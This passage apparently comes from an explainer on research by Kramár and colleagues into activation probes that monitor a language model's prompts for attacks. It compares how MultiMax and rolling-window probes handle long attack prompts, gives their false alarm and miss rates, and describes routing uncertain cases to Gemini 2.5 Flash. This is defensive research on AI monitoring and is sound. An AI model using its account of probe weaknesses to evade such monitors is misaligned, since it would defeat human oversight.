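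Taking the highest score instead of the average prevents this dilution. The MultiMax probe has several sets of weights, called heads, and adds up the highest token score from each. In the example, the highest token score is 4 however long the prompt is. But a long prompt also has more chances to produce a high score by accident. If each token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of setting off a false alarm, the chance for a whole prompt would be

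1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ,

where n is the number of tokens. This is 0.04% for 400 tokens and 59% for 900,000. The 20-head MultiMax probe shows the same weakness, since it caught every long attack but flagged 82.1% of the harmless long prompts.

The selected probe computes a weighted average over each stretch of ten tokens and takes the highest of these averages, so a single unusual token has less effect. It missed only 3.0% of the long attacks, though its training data contained no long prompts. Training an attention probe on long prompts worked about as well, but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

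Kramár and colleagues set each probe's threshold on data that differed from both the training and the test data. They gave false alarms on ordinary requests ten times as much weight as missed attacks, because attacks are rare. The selected probe still flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts, or 7,000 in every million, which is too many for people to review, but a second model could check them. When they sent Gemini 2.5 Flash the 8% of prompts on which the probe was least certain, the combination made fewer weighted errors than either monitor alone, though the margins of error were wide.
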